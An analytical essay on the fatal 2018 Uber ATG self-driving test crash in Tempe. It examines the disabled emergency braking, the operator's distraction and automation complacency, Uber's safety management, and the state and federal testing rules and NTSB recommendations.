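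Tests by the European car safety program Euro NCAP provide further, less direct evidence. Euro NCAP had last tested the XC90 before it introduced pedestrian braking tests, so the NTSB used its results for the 2017 Volvo S90, a sedan with the same generation of technology. At speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph), the S90 avoided adults crossing the road. When a child ran out from behind parked vehicles, it avoided the child at up to 40 km/h (25 mph) and reduced the impact at up to 60 km/h. The car in Tempe was traveling about 7 mph faster than the highest of these speeds.

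Such systems also perform unevenly across situations. In daytime tests listed on IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90* page, which cover 2022 and later cars, the S90 avoided a crossing child at 12 mph, but at 25 mph it slowed by only 12 mph before impact. Herzberg's case was easier in some ways, because she was an adult walking steadily across an open road, but it was dark and the car was going much faster.

Volvo's system would probably have reduced the impact speed substantially, if not prevented the crash. The evidence that it would have prevented the crash entirely is weaker, and the Board wrote that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" it. Even a substantially slower impact would have been much better than one at 39 mph, and Uber ATG could have achieved that without making its own software better at recognizing pedestrians.

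### What Uber ATG changed

When Uber ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's collision warning and AEB on while the ADS was driving. It had moved its own radars to a frequency where they still worked but no longer interfered with Volvo's. It had also worked with Volvo on a priority rule that determines, based on the circumstances, which system's braking command the car carries out.

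The two companies solved the incompatibility within nine months of the crash, so neither of the original reasons for switching off Volvo's system was a permanent obstacle to running it alongside Uber's. The NTSB does not report what the fix cost, or whether anyone had proposed it earlier.

Uber ATG also changed its own emergency rule. It first shortened action suppression, testing the effects as it went, and then removed it. It allowed the ADS to brake as hard as its limits permitted even when this would only make a crash less severe, and it raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the new limit, the car could reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

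The company reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking as a result. This is encouraging, but the cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph, and Uber ATG had made other technical and operational changes at the same time. Under the new limits, a car can stop within about 11 meters at 25 mph, compared with 30 meters at 43 mph. At the lower speed, the software therefore has more time to determine whether an object is a real hazard and less need to brake hard on uncertain evidence. The Pittsburgh results do not show whether Uber ATG could have removed action suppression at 45 mph in Tempe without the false alarms it feared.

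## Why was the operator not watching the road?

With Volvo's automatic emergency braking off and Uber ATG's own braking held back, the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the last protection for anyone in the car's path. She spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

### What the job required

Vasquez was 44 and had worked for Uber ATG since June 2017. According to the NTSB, operators had to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Uber ATG chose this posture to keep them alert and ready to take over.

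Operators also had to use a tablet mounted on the center stack to record events for the engineers. They "tagged" unusual events outside the car, odd behavior by the automated driving system, and problems with the onboard equipment. While the car was moving, a tag took only one or two touches.

Uber ATG expected operators to take control only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. An operator who saw a person ahead therefore had to judge from the car's behavior whether it would react.

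Uber ATG prohibited phone use while operating a car and on paper treated it as a firing offense. Arizona law also forbids watching television while driving.

### Where she was looking

NTSB investigators timed the operator's glances using video from a camera in the car that faced her. She looked toward the bottom of the center console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or 34 percent of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the posted limit travels a third of a mile. That look came on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash and on the same section of Mill Avenue where the crash happened.

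In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Most of these glances were short, but seven lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. She began her final look down 6 seconds before impact, just before the sensors first detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact. Courthouse News reported that a separate count by Tempe police found she looked away from the road for almost 7 of the nearly 22 minutes the car was moving, also about a third, but that police thought she looked up only half a second before the crash.

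Police also obtained records from the streaming service Hulu. Vasquez's account played *The Voice*, a television talent show, from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Police said she seemed to smirk or laugh at times while looking down (Sperling, 2018).

Vasquez gave a different account. Phoenix New Times reported that she told police both her phones were in the car but she had not been using them. She told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been attending to the tablet. The tablet's records do not support this. She last used it 19 minutes before the crash, and nothing it displayed afterward needed a response. She could have looked at it without touching it, but the video shows her looking below it.

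### Watching or listening?

In 2021, after a grand jury had indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that she was only listening to the show through the car's speakers, which Uber allowed. They said she was looking down at work messages on Slack, which Uber required operators to monitor during their shifts.

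The lawyers' argument depends on where Vasquez's two phones were. Her work phone had a black case and her personal phone a gold one. According to the lawyers, the video shows her placing the work phone by her right knee before the drive. Hulu was installed only on the personal phone, which she picked up after the crash from what appeared to be the passenger seat. If the lawyers are right, the NTSB named the wrong phone in its statement of probable cause.

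Kratter and Morrison (2022) complained in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county attorney, that prosecutors had never answered this point. The prosecutors had written that Vasquez could present her "alternative account" at trial, and that they did not have to put every such theory before a grand jury. There was no trial because she pleaded guilty to endangerment (Gizmodo, *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death*).

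The lawyers' version also has weaknesses. They place both phones in different locations from those Vasquez described to the NTSB. They cite no message that arrived during the drive, although they believe the police's software could not recover Slack messages. A duty to read messages would also conflict with Uber ATG's ban on phone use, though companies do sometimes give conflicting instructions.

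There is very strong evidence that the show was playing, but the evidence that the operator was watching it is weaker than the NTSB's wording suggests, since she could have laughed at something she heard. Her eyes were off the road either way, but whether she was watching the show or reading work messages matters for explaining why, because reading those messages would have been part of the job as Uber had set it up.

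### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB also considered whether someone watching the road would have avoided the crash. Nothing blocked the operator's view of Herzberg in the last 5.6 seconds before impact, and investigators judged that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough.

But 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a curve beneath a highway overpass. Drivers in a curve do not usually scan outside their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed a person off to the left. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from Herzberg, just after she had entered the left through lane. From then on she was in the area that drivers normally scan on a straight road.

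The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator had 1.9 seconds after the curve to start braking, or 3.5 seconds after the sensors' first detection. It reported this as a range of 2 to 4 seconds. The lower figure rises to about 2.6 seconds if it is calculated from braking distance, because the car needed only about 73 of the 243 feet to stop.

It is harder to determine when a driver would have noticed a person in dark clothes at night. In a police test, an officer driving toward the site at 5 mph could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet, but that officer was looking for her. A Tempe detective adjusted for this and other factors, which reduced the distance to 143 feet. According to Kratter and Morrison, the detective then told the grand jury that an average person could have stopped in time, but assumed a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The detective's report also included a calculation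 using 1.25 seconds, the top of the published range, in which the car would still have hit Herzberg at 12 mph.

The table uses the detective's figures of 43.5 mph for speed and 68.5 feet for braking distance. The first two rows are the detective's scenarios, and the last two are illustrative additions.

| Operator notices Herzberg at | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 143 feet | 0.5 s | Stops about 43 feet short |
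| 143 feet | 1.25 s | Hits her at 12 mph |
| 243 feet | 1.25 s | Stops about 95 feet short |
| 243 feet | 2.5 s | Stops about 15 feet short |

The lawyers also argue that starting from the NTSB's 243 feet would have led the detective to a completely different conclusion. The longer distance weakens their case, because even a slow reaction would then have been enough. They argue more convincingly that a driver might not have noticed the pedestrian that early.

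These calculations describe a driver, who knows that the car will not brake by itself. An operator who sees someone in the road may wait a moment to see whether it does, especially under instructions to intervene only when a collision is imminent. The NTSB's geometry left about a second for such hesitation, and the detective's left none. The Board's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe seems about right.

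### Why people stop monitoring reliable machines

The NTSB attributed the long distraction to automation complacency. The research it cites includes a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in which volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation in 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the first group was doing much worse. It caught roughly a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, while the second group caught about four in five.

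When the volunteers had nothing to do except monitor, they did it well regardless of how the routine behaved, so complacency seems to depend partly on what else competes for a person's attention. This complicates the comparison with Tempe, where monitoring was most of the job. But the laboratory sessions were short and contained repeated failures, while Uber ATG's operators could drive for up to ten hours a shift, for months, and an operator with a phone could give herself a competing task.

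The NTSB also cites earlier research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Someone who expects a fault keeps checking for it. As faults become rarer, each check is less likely to find one, and looking away is less likely to have consequences.

Better software can therefore make the human operator a less reliable backup. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes ten dangerous mistakes in a given distance and the operator misses 5 percent of them, so that on average 0.5 go uncorrected. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one but the operator now misses 40 percent, an average of 0.4 go uncorrected, and the car is only slightly safer even though its software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

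Drivers of ordinary cars with Level 2 assistance have behaved similarly. The NTSB included inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Green's *Death By Uber 4* cites research by Large and colleagues (2017), who found that people supervising an automated car spent more and more time on other activities as they came to trust it.

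Vasquez had plenty of time to develop such trust. She had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times with the ADS driving. The timing of her longest look down suggests that each lap took about 23.5 minutes, which would add up to nearly 29 hours.

She may also have learned to expect a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS detected a problem with itself and alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But when it misjudged Herzberg's path, it gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. An operator who had come to rely on alerts would have had nothing to prompt her to look up before then.

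### Complacency or a broken rule?

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency", though it also described the 26.5-second look as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Calling this complacency can seem too generous. The video shows her placing a phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive, and the show started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the monotony of that night's trip could not have caused either. Uber ATG also taught operators its phone rule in their first week of training.

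The two descriptions are compatible if complacency builds up over months, because a decision the operator made in the garage could rest on what she had learned about the car over dozens of earlier laps. Her glances fit this explanation. She looked down 23 times in three minutes, which means she also kept looking back up, and she seems to have been checking the road about as often as she thought the car required.

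Green goes further, arguing that her behavior was inevitable. He says no one could watch the same road attentively for 73 laps, and he objects to the word "complacency" because it places the fault "in the human's head rather than the circumstances". He thinks asking whether she was watching Hulu or reading work messages distracts from asking what made her comfortable looking away at all.

Green's question is a good one, but the evidence does not show that the operator's behavior was inevitable. Everyone's attention wanders, but watching a television show is a decision, and the research the NTSB cites does not show that most people would make it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG caught 18 operators on video breaking the phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The Tempe center alone had 254 operators at the time of the crash, so the known offenders were a small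 minority. However, Uber ATG rarely reviewed the videos, so the true number may have been much higher.

Video from Vasquez's earlier shifts would be better evidence. If she had watched the road closely in her first weeks alone and looked away more as the months passed, that would point to complacency. If she had used her phone from the start, that would suggest she was disregarding the rule. Investigators found no sign that Uber ATG had examined any video of her before the crash, and the NTSB's glance analysis covers only the final trip.

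If her lawyers are right about the phones, most of the objection no longer holds. In their 2022 letter, Kratter and Morrison even assert that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to keep them from becoming complacent. If the lawyers are wrong, "typical" fairly describes her failure to monitor the car, but it fits her choice to watch a show less well. Breaking a rule can still be predictable, however, and a person alone at night with a monotonous job and a phone within reach is more likely than most to do it.

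### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began her training, Uber ATG put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber ATG gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It said this allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had started as a tagger and switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

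The NTSB found that the tablet had made tagging simpler, but that one person now had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road. This extra work probably did not contribute directly to the crash, because Vasquez tagged nothing in the last 19 minutes. If operators also had to follow Slack messages, a second person could have taken over that task.

The loss of the second operator was probably more important. Kratter and Morrison quote an Uber spokesman who told the New York Times at the time that the second person was there only for data tasks, not for safety. A tagger busy with a laptop might also have missed Herzberg. But the NTSB also saw the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities, and it is much harder to watch a television show, or to look down for 26.5 seconds, next to a colleague. Uber ATG also encouraged operators to report each other's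 violations, which was impossible when an operator was alone in the car.

An Uber technical program manager made a similar argument to Tempe police after the crash, according to the lawyers' summary of the call. The manager described the second operator as a major safeguard against complacency and said other operators had fallen asleep while monitoring a car.

No one seems to have measured how much difference the second person made. The 18 phone violations span the months before and after the change, so comparing the two periods might have helped, but the NTSB does not report how many violations occurred in each.

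When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber ATG again put two people in each car, and the one in the passenger seat, who did the tagging, now also had to watch the road. The company also installed a camera that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. On the night of the crash, more than 20 minutes before the car reached Herzberg, Vasquez looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds, which was long enough to set off such a camera.

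## Which decisions at Uber left the tests with so few safeguards?

Uber ATG's test cars had a camera facing the operator before the crash, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB found similar gaps throughout the division and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture.

### The four parts of a safety management system

The NTSB measured Uber ATG against a safety management system (SMS), a formal, organization-wide way of managing risk that is most common in aviation. An SMS has four parts: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. No federal rule required Uber ATG to have one.

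**Safety policy** determines who is responsible for safety and how they should manage it. Uber ATG had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The same person had to keep the test cars running and decide when it was too risky to run them. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the division had a technical "System Safety" team, but no department or manager dedicated to the safety of the test drives. Staff were guided by Uber's general company values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets." Uber ATG also had no fatigue program. The only communication about fatigue it could show investigators was a memo of 7 February 2018, which reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

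**Safety risk management** means identifying hazards and deciding how to control them, ideally before making a change. The NTSB found that Uber ATG's system had too few backups for a car that its engineers expected to make mistakes. After the crash, Uber ATG's internal audit recommended building risk management into every phase of operations before the cars returned to the road.

**Safety assurance** means checking that the controls work. Uber ATG's policy was to test operators for drugs before hiring them, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. But testing varied from site to site, and only employees who had started by May 2017 took a test before they were hired. Vasquez, who joined in June, never took one. Her supervisor came to the scene right after the crash but did not ask for a test.

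**Safety promotion** covers training and communication. The NTSB criticized Uber ATG for putting its phone ban in a larger policy booklet, without a separate document for operators to sign. This is one of the NTSB's weaker criticisms, because Vasquez had signed a form agreeing to follow the booklet's rules, and the instruction not to use phones in the driver's seat was also on posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe.

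The wording of the ban may have been a bigger problem than its place in the booklet. It prohibited using a "hand-held mobile device" while driving but allowed a mounted, hands-free device for work. A separate disciplinary policy made any "physical use" of a phone a firing offense. Neither rule clearly covered a phone playing a show in the console. The internal audit later recommended reinforcing the guidelines on private and work use of personal devices. That recommendation is consistent with the claim by Vasquez's lawyers that operators used phones for work, but does not confirm it.

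Uber ATG also paid bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Vasquez earned one for the last quarter of 2017, her first months as a sole operator. Safety was not one of the criteria, and the audit recommended changing how the company measured operators' performance to reward safety and attentiveness.

### The decisions in order

The table lists the main decisions that affected the safeguards in the Tempe tests. The information comes from the NTSB's record, except the date of the braking rule and the second reason for it, which come from press reports.

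| Date | Decision | Reason offered | Safeguard lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Switch off Volvo's emergency braking while the ADS drives | Conflict between the two systems | An independent backup |
| After May 2017 | Hire operators without a drug test | None | Screening of new operators |
| September–October 2017 | Put one operator in each car instead of two | A new tablet made tagging simpler, and more cars could run | A second observer |
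| November 2017 | Stop carrying passengers | Focus on development | None |
| November 2017 (reported) | Withhold hard braking in emergencies | False alarms; reportedly also passenger comfort | The ADS's own emergency braking |
| Until the crash | Review operator videos only occasionally | None | A check on attention |

Uber ATG told the NTSB that the change to one operator per car was "an operational decision". In principle, it let Uber run twice as many cars with the same number of staff. Fortune reported that another developer, General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, used two people per car.

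The second person did more than data tasks, according to the NTSB's operations report. The "co-pilot" also identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the base. Calling out road signs required the co-pilot to watch the road for at least part of the trip.

If the press reports have the date right, a few weeks after removing the second operator, Uber ATG changed the software so that the car relied on the one remaining operator to brake in an emergency. Each change had a plausible reason, but together they left one person responsible for nearly all the protection, and the NTSB describes no risk assessment that considered them together.

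### Who checked the operators?

Uber ATG told the NTSB that managers examined the videos at random, but it also said that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, which means most were not random. It could not document how often they did so, because it kept records only when a check found a violation.

These checks found the 18 operators who broke the phone rule. Uber ATG's disciplinary policy called for firing all of them, but half kept their jobs. Checks usually followed a report from a colleague, and no colleague had ever reported Vasquez.

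With only one operator in each car, such reports became even less likely, but Uber ATG did not introduce regular video reviews to compensate.

Regular reviews of operator video would not have taken long. Each supervisor in Tempe had about 16 operators, so watching ten minutes of video of each operator per week, for example, would have taken about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Vasquez looked down so often on the night of the crash that a ten-minute sample from that night would very probably have shown it, though a sample from her earlier trips might not have.

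### What was driving the decisions?

The NTSB's reports contain little about why Uber ATG was in such a hurry. Most of what is public comes from The Information, Business Insider and the New York Times, whose reporters relied largely on unnamed current and former employees. Carl Macrae, who studies organizational risk at the University of Nottingham, combined these press reports with the NTSB's documents and Uber's own safety reviews in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He considers the press reports well sourced but notes that parts of them are contested.

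The best-documented of these claims concerns software testing. According to Macrae, new software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests. The NTSB's operations report supports this. Uber ATG's internal audit recommended expanding the "formal test track suite" and consistently requiring software to pass it before road testing. So the company had track tests but did not always require software to pass them. The audit made the same recommendation about offline testing, which does not use a car on the road. Press reports also say that Uber ATG neglected simulation and paid its simulation engineers less than their colleagues, but they rely on insiders' accounts.

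The Information reported that Uber employees could not halt testing, while staff at other developers could. After the crash, Uber ATG introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee raise a problem and request a suspension of testing. This gives the claim some indirect support, because the company would have had less reason to introduce concern reporting if employees could already do this.

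The evidence also partly supports reports of pressure to accumulate miles. Insiders told Business Insider that leaders were preoccupied with how many miles the cars drove themselves, that operators felt pressure to maximize that number, and that this contributed to the move to one operator per car. Uber ATG's official explanation for the move, that it wanted to run more cars, is consistent with the insiders' account. In its 2018 safety report, Uber acknowledged that counting miles could create "perverse incentives". But none of these documents shows that anyone set a mileage target for Vasquez or her shift.

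Other claims rest almost entirely on unnamed sources. The New York Times reported that Uber had disbanded a small team of drivers who specialized in testing the cars in difficult situations. If so, the company lost people whose job was to find the software's weaknesses, and had to rely more on finding them by chance during ordinary driving.

Uber ATG was reportedly aiming to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, while Uber's new chief executive was considering closing the division. His predecessor, Travis Kalanick, had said publicly in 2016 that if Uber was not among the first to have self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing".

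This pressure may have influenced the braking rule. Business Insider reported that in November 2017 Uber ATG introduced "rider-experience metrics" that allowed one bad experience per ride, and disabled emergency braking and swerving a few days later. It soon restored swerving. Concern for comfort is compatible with the company's explanation that it wanted to avoid false alarms, since braking hard for a false alarm is also uncomfortable for passengers. But the test cars stopped carrying passengers that same month, so if comfort was part of the reason, Uber ATG disabled emergency braking for the sake of future customers.

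### The warning of 13 March

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber ATG's testing operations, sent an email to executives and lawyers. The recipients included Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, according to Highways Magazine's *Uber exec “warned of safety dangers before fatal crash”* (2018). The Information published the email in December 2018 and had checked Miller's claims with current and former employees, Fortune (2018) reported.

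Miller wrote that some operators lacked proper training and kept their jobs "even if they repeatedly screwed up". He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also advised driving the cars no more than necessary, because the fleet was producing more incidents than the staff could review. Macrae cites The Information's account of two near misses, including one in which a car drove onto the pavement. Nobody reviewed either near miss for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them.

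The email is better evidence than an anonymous interview because it has a date and a named author who worked in test operations. It also predates the crash, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. But it is one manager's view, and some of its claims are hard to compare with the official record. Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). That would be about 14 times in one month, while the NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents in about 18 months of automated driving. Miller may have included minor damage and accidents under manual control, or the NTSB's list may have been incomplete.

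The Information also reported that, in the three weeks before the crash, operators had to intervene every one to three miles. That rate seems to conflict with the idea that Vasquez stopped paying attention because the system rarely failed. However, on the night of the crash the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without a break, or roughly 9 miles at the pace of her first lap. The reported rate may have been an average that included harder routes and routine takeovers. If so, the car could have seemed very reliable to an operator on the Tempe loop even though the system as a whole was not.

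Miller left Uber that same month. The crash came only five days after his email, so it does not by itself prove that executives ignored the email. But they could have acted on its main proposal almost immediately by running fewer cars and putting two people in each.

### Does "safety culture" explain the failures?

NTSB chairman Sumwalt called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The Board summed up those actions and decisions as an inadequate safety culture.

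Safety culture consists largely of shared values and attitudes, but the evidence in the Board's report is mostly about missing plans, staff and checks. The Board inferred from these gaps that people at Uber ATG did not value safety enough. Its reasoning is also somewhat circular, because it treats poor oversight of operators as a sign of the inadequate culture and then concludes that the culture produced the poor oversight. Unless there is separate evidence about the culture, the term adds little to the list of failures.

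Investigators found no evidence that Vasquez was impaired, so the missing drug tests did not contribute to the crash. For that reason, they help to show whether the lack of oversight was an isolated mistake. Uber had a rule or a tool for drug testing, video reviews and track tests but did not use it consistently in any of the three, which makes a common cause more likely.

That common cause could still be something other than values. According to the NTSB's operations report, Uber ATG grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years, and its procedures may not have kept up. The lack of an independent safety department or pressure to launch a taxi service could also explain the pattern. The remedies differ because a company can create a safety department within months but cannot simply order its employees to have different values.

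Knowing what happened when someone raised a safety concern would help tell these explanations apart, and the press reports are more informative about this than the NTSB's findings. Macrae cites insiders who said that some leaders discouraged dissent and that employees were afraid to speak up. If they are right, a safety department might have had little influence. Miller had also urged executives to work on "a culture rooted in safety", so at least one manager had reached a diagnosis similar to the NTSB's before the crash.

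Macrae uses "culture" more narrowly than the Board does. He classifies the missing safety management system and the lack of safety expertise as organizational problems, and reserves "cultural" for problems such as the focus on mileage, the discouragement of concerns and the assumption that a person can monitor a machine for hours. His usage is clearer because it separates what the company failed to set up from what its people believed. But he relies heavily on press reports for the cultural problems, and he describes his framework as provisional because it rests on a single case.

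Uber ATG showed some concern for safety. It trained operators for at least three weeks, installed cameras in its cars and fired some people who broke the phone rule. The best-supported explanation, which is narrower than the Board's, is that no one at Uber ATG had the expertise, the independence and the specific duty to ask how each change would affect the safety of the tests. Leaders' attitudes may well explain why nobody had that job, but the public evidence for this is weaker.

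### The reorganization and the sale

Uber ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe center in May 2018. It then carried out an internal audit and commissioned an external review. According to Macrae, a former NTSB leader led the external review. The review recommended a safety management system and a senior manager for operational safety.

Uber created a separate safety department under a new manager with long experience in the field. It moved the operational safety and training teams out of the operations department, so those responsible for safe testing no longer reported to those running the tests. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, introduced a fatigue program and had operators sign the phone policy separately. Its records showed that it was now doing the drug tests its policy required.

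The SMS took longer. In May 2019 it was still "in its infancy", according to the NTSB's operations report, and Uber ATG expected to complete it by 2024. A year later, FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that the company had implemented an aviation-style SMS, though given the original schedule, the SMS was probably still incomplete. Christopher SanGiovanni, Uber ATG's director of organizational safety, said that examining a company's underlying assumptions and values was "really difficult".

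The NTSB thought the organizational changes might have the greatest long-term benefit, and that the changes as a whole showed a shift in Uber ATG's approach to safety. But it concluded only that the planned SMS, along with better oversight of operators, "begins to address" the deficiencies, and it recommended that the company complete the SMS. In testimony prepared for the Senate, the NTSB (2019) acknowledged Uber ATG's improvements but said it remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers.

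In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a self-driving company. Uber completed the sale in January 2021, about three years before its safety management system was due to be fully in place.

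## What did regulators require of such tests then, and what do they require now?

Uber ATG had no formal safety plan for its tests in Tempe, and neither the federal government nor Arizona required one. The company did not have to apply for permission to run the tests.

### Between two regulators

In the United States, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets minimum safety standards for new vehicles and can act on defects. The states license drivers and decide how people may use vehicles on their roads.

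The Tempe test satisfied both sets of rules. The Volvo met every federal standard, and the NTSB found that it still did after Uber ATG added its sensors and computers. Switching off Volvo's AEB did not violate any standard either, because none required a car to have it. The operator had a valid driver's license. But the safety of the test depended on how well one person could supervise an unfinished system for hours, which neither vehicle standards nor driving tests measure.

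Each regulator's inaction also made the other's job harder. Without a federal assessment, a state had little information for judging whether a developer's tests were safe. NHTSA left it to the states to regulate how test cars were operated, but 21 states still had no rules on testing in June 2019.

### Arizona's two orders

Arizona was one of the 29 states that had rules, but its rules were minimal. Governor Doug Ducey's executive order of August 2015 allowed automated vehicles on public roads with or without a person inside. The only requirement for operating the ADS was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, direct the vehicle's movement if necessary.

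Ducey signed a second order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) a written statement confirming that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe state such as a complete stop if its system failed, and met registration and insurance requirements. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and ADOT had no process for checking it.

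The order required only that a car with a person inside comply with existing laws and ADOT's regulations. Uber ATG always had an operator in the car, so it submitted nothing.

The distinction assumes that a person in the driver's seat is a reliable safeguard, and research on automation complacency gives good reason to doubt that. The NTSB (2023) criticized the federal truck regulator for making a similar assumption about licensed drivers in partly automated trucks.

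The Board named ADOT's insufficient oversight as a factor in the crash. That is a little harsh, because the governor wrote the orders and did not tell the department to require applications. Still, ADOT could add rules "necessary to support" automated vehicles, according to the US Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations*. That wording suggests rules to help testing more than to restrict it.

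Eight days after the crash, Ducey directed ADOT to suspend Uber ATG's testing. Other companies could continue under the same rules.

### California and Pennsylvania

California had required a permit to test self-driving cars since 2014. In December 2016, Uber began driving test cars in San Francisco without one, arguing that the rule did not apply because its cars still needed a person to monitor them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona. Arizona's Department of Transportation welcomed the company in a news release, advertising that "there are no special permits or licensing required" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*).

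Pennsylvania, where Uber ATG had its headquarters, had no testing guidance at the time of the crash. The state published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told NTSB investigators that the crash had significantly influenced them. The table compares the three states' rules for tests with an operator in the car, as the NTSB described them in 2019.

| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania (from July 2018) |
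|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | None | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Preparation | No special requirement | Operator training and earlier tests in controlled conditions | Operator training, simulation and closed-course tests, plus a federal self-assessment or a state risk plan |
| Operator's attention | No special requirement | Must drive or actively monitor | The same, plus measures against fatigue and inattention |
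| Number of operators | One is enough | One is enough | Above 25 mph, two, or one with enhanced training |

Pennsylvania's process was voluntary, but all six developers testing there applied. The state asked each for more information before approving its application. All six used two operators per car.

It is unclear whether a permit system like California's would have saved Herzberg. Uber obtained a California permit in 2017, several months before it moved to one operator per car, and a review at the start of testing cannot catch later changes. Pennsylvania's guidance addressed the staffing problem more directly. At 45 mph, Uber ATG would have needed either a second operator or extra training for the one it had, and it might have chosen the training.

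California requires developers to report each year how often a person or the system disengages the automated driving. Critics cited by the NTSB argue that the requirement could tempt a developer to keep the system engaged when it should hand over control. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer.

### Voluntary reports to the federal government

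NHTSA's first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016, outlined a plan to ask developers for a safety self-assessment, a report on how they were managing safety. NHTSA said it might require these reports in the future. A year later, the second version of the policy listed 12 topics for the reports to cover, such as how the system detects objects and how it interacts with people, but it kept the reports voluntary and said NHTSA would not approve or reject them.

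By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had sent NHTSA a safety report, while 62 held permits to test in California, so at least 46 companies with permission to test on public roads had not sent one. Uber ATG submitted its own in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

Some of the reports were also detailed while others "read like marketing brochures", NTSB investigator Ensar Becic said, according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). NHTSA only encouraged developers to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement, the issue most relevant to Tempe, was "reasonable and appropriate". NHTSA had subtitled the policy "A Vision for Safety", and NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy suggested renaming it "A Vision For Lax Safety".

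### The NTSB's recommendations and the replies

The Board made six recommendations. One asked Uber ATG to finish its safety management system, and the other five went to public bodies and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state officials. The Board sent them on 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Latest recorded status |
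|---|---|---|
| Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads (H-19-47) | NHTSA | Open, response unacceptable |
| Evaluate these reports continually, including whether the developer monitors its operators adequately (H-19-48) | NHTSA | Open, response unacceptable |
| Require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and operator inattention (H-19-49) | Arizona | No closure recorded |
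| Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit (H-19-50) | Arizona | No closure recorded |
| Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the two measures above (H-19-51) | AAMVA | Closed in December 2020, action acceptable |

The ratings come from the NTSB's 2023 letter to the truck regulator. A later NTSB web page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, includes closures up to September 2024 but shows none for the recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona. The NTSB has closed only one of the five recommendations, in which it asked an association to inform and encourage others, a much easier task than changing a rule.

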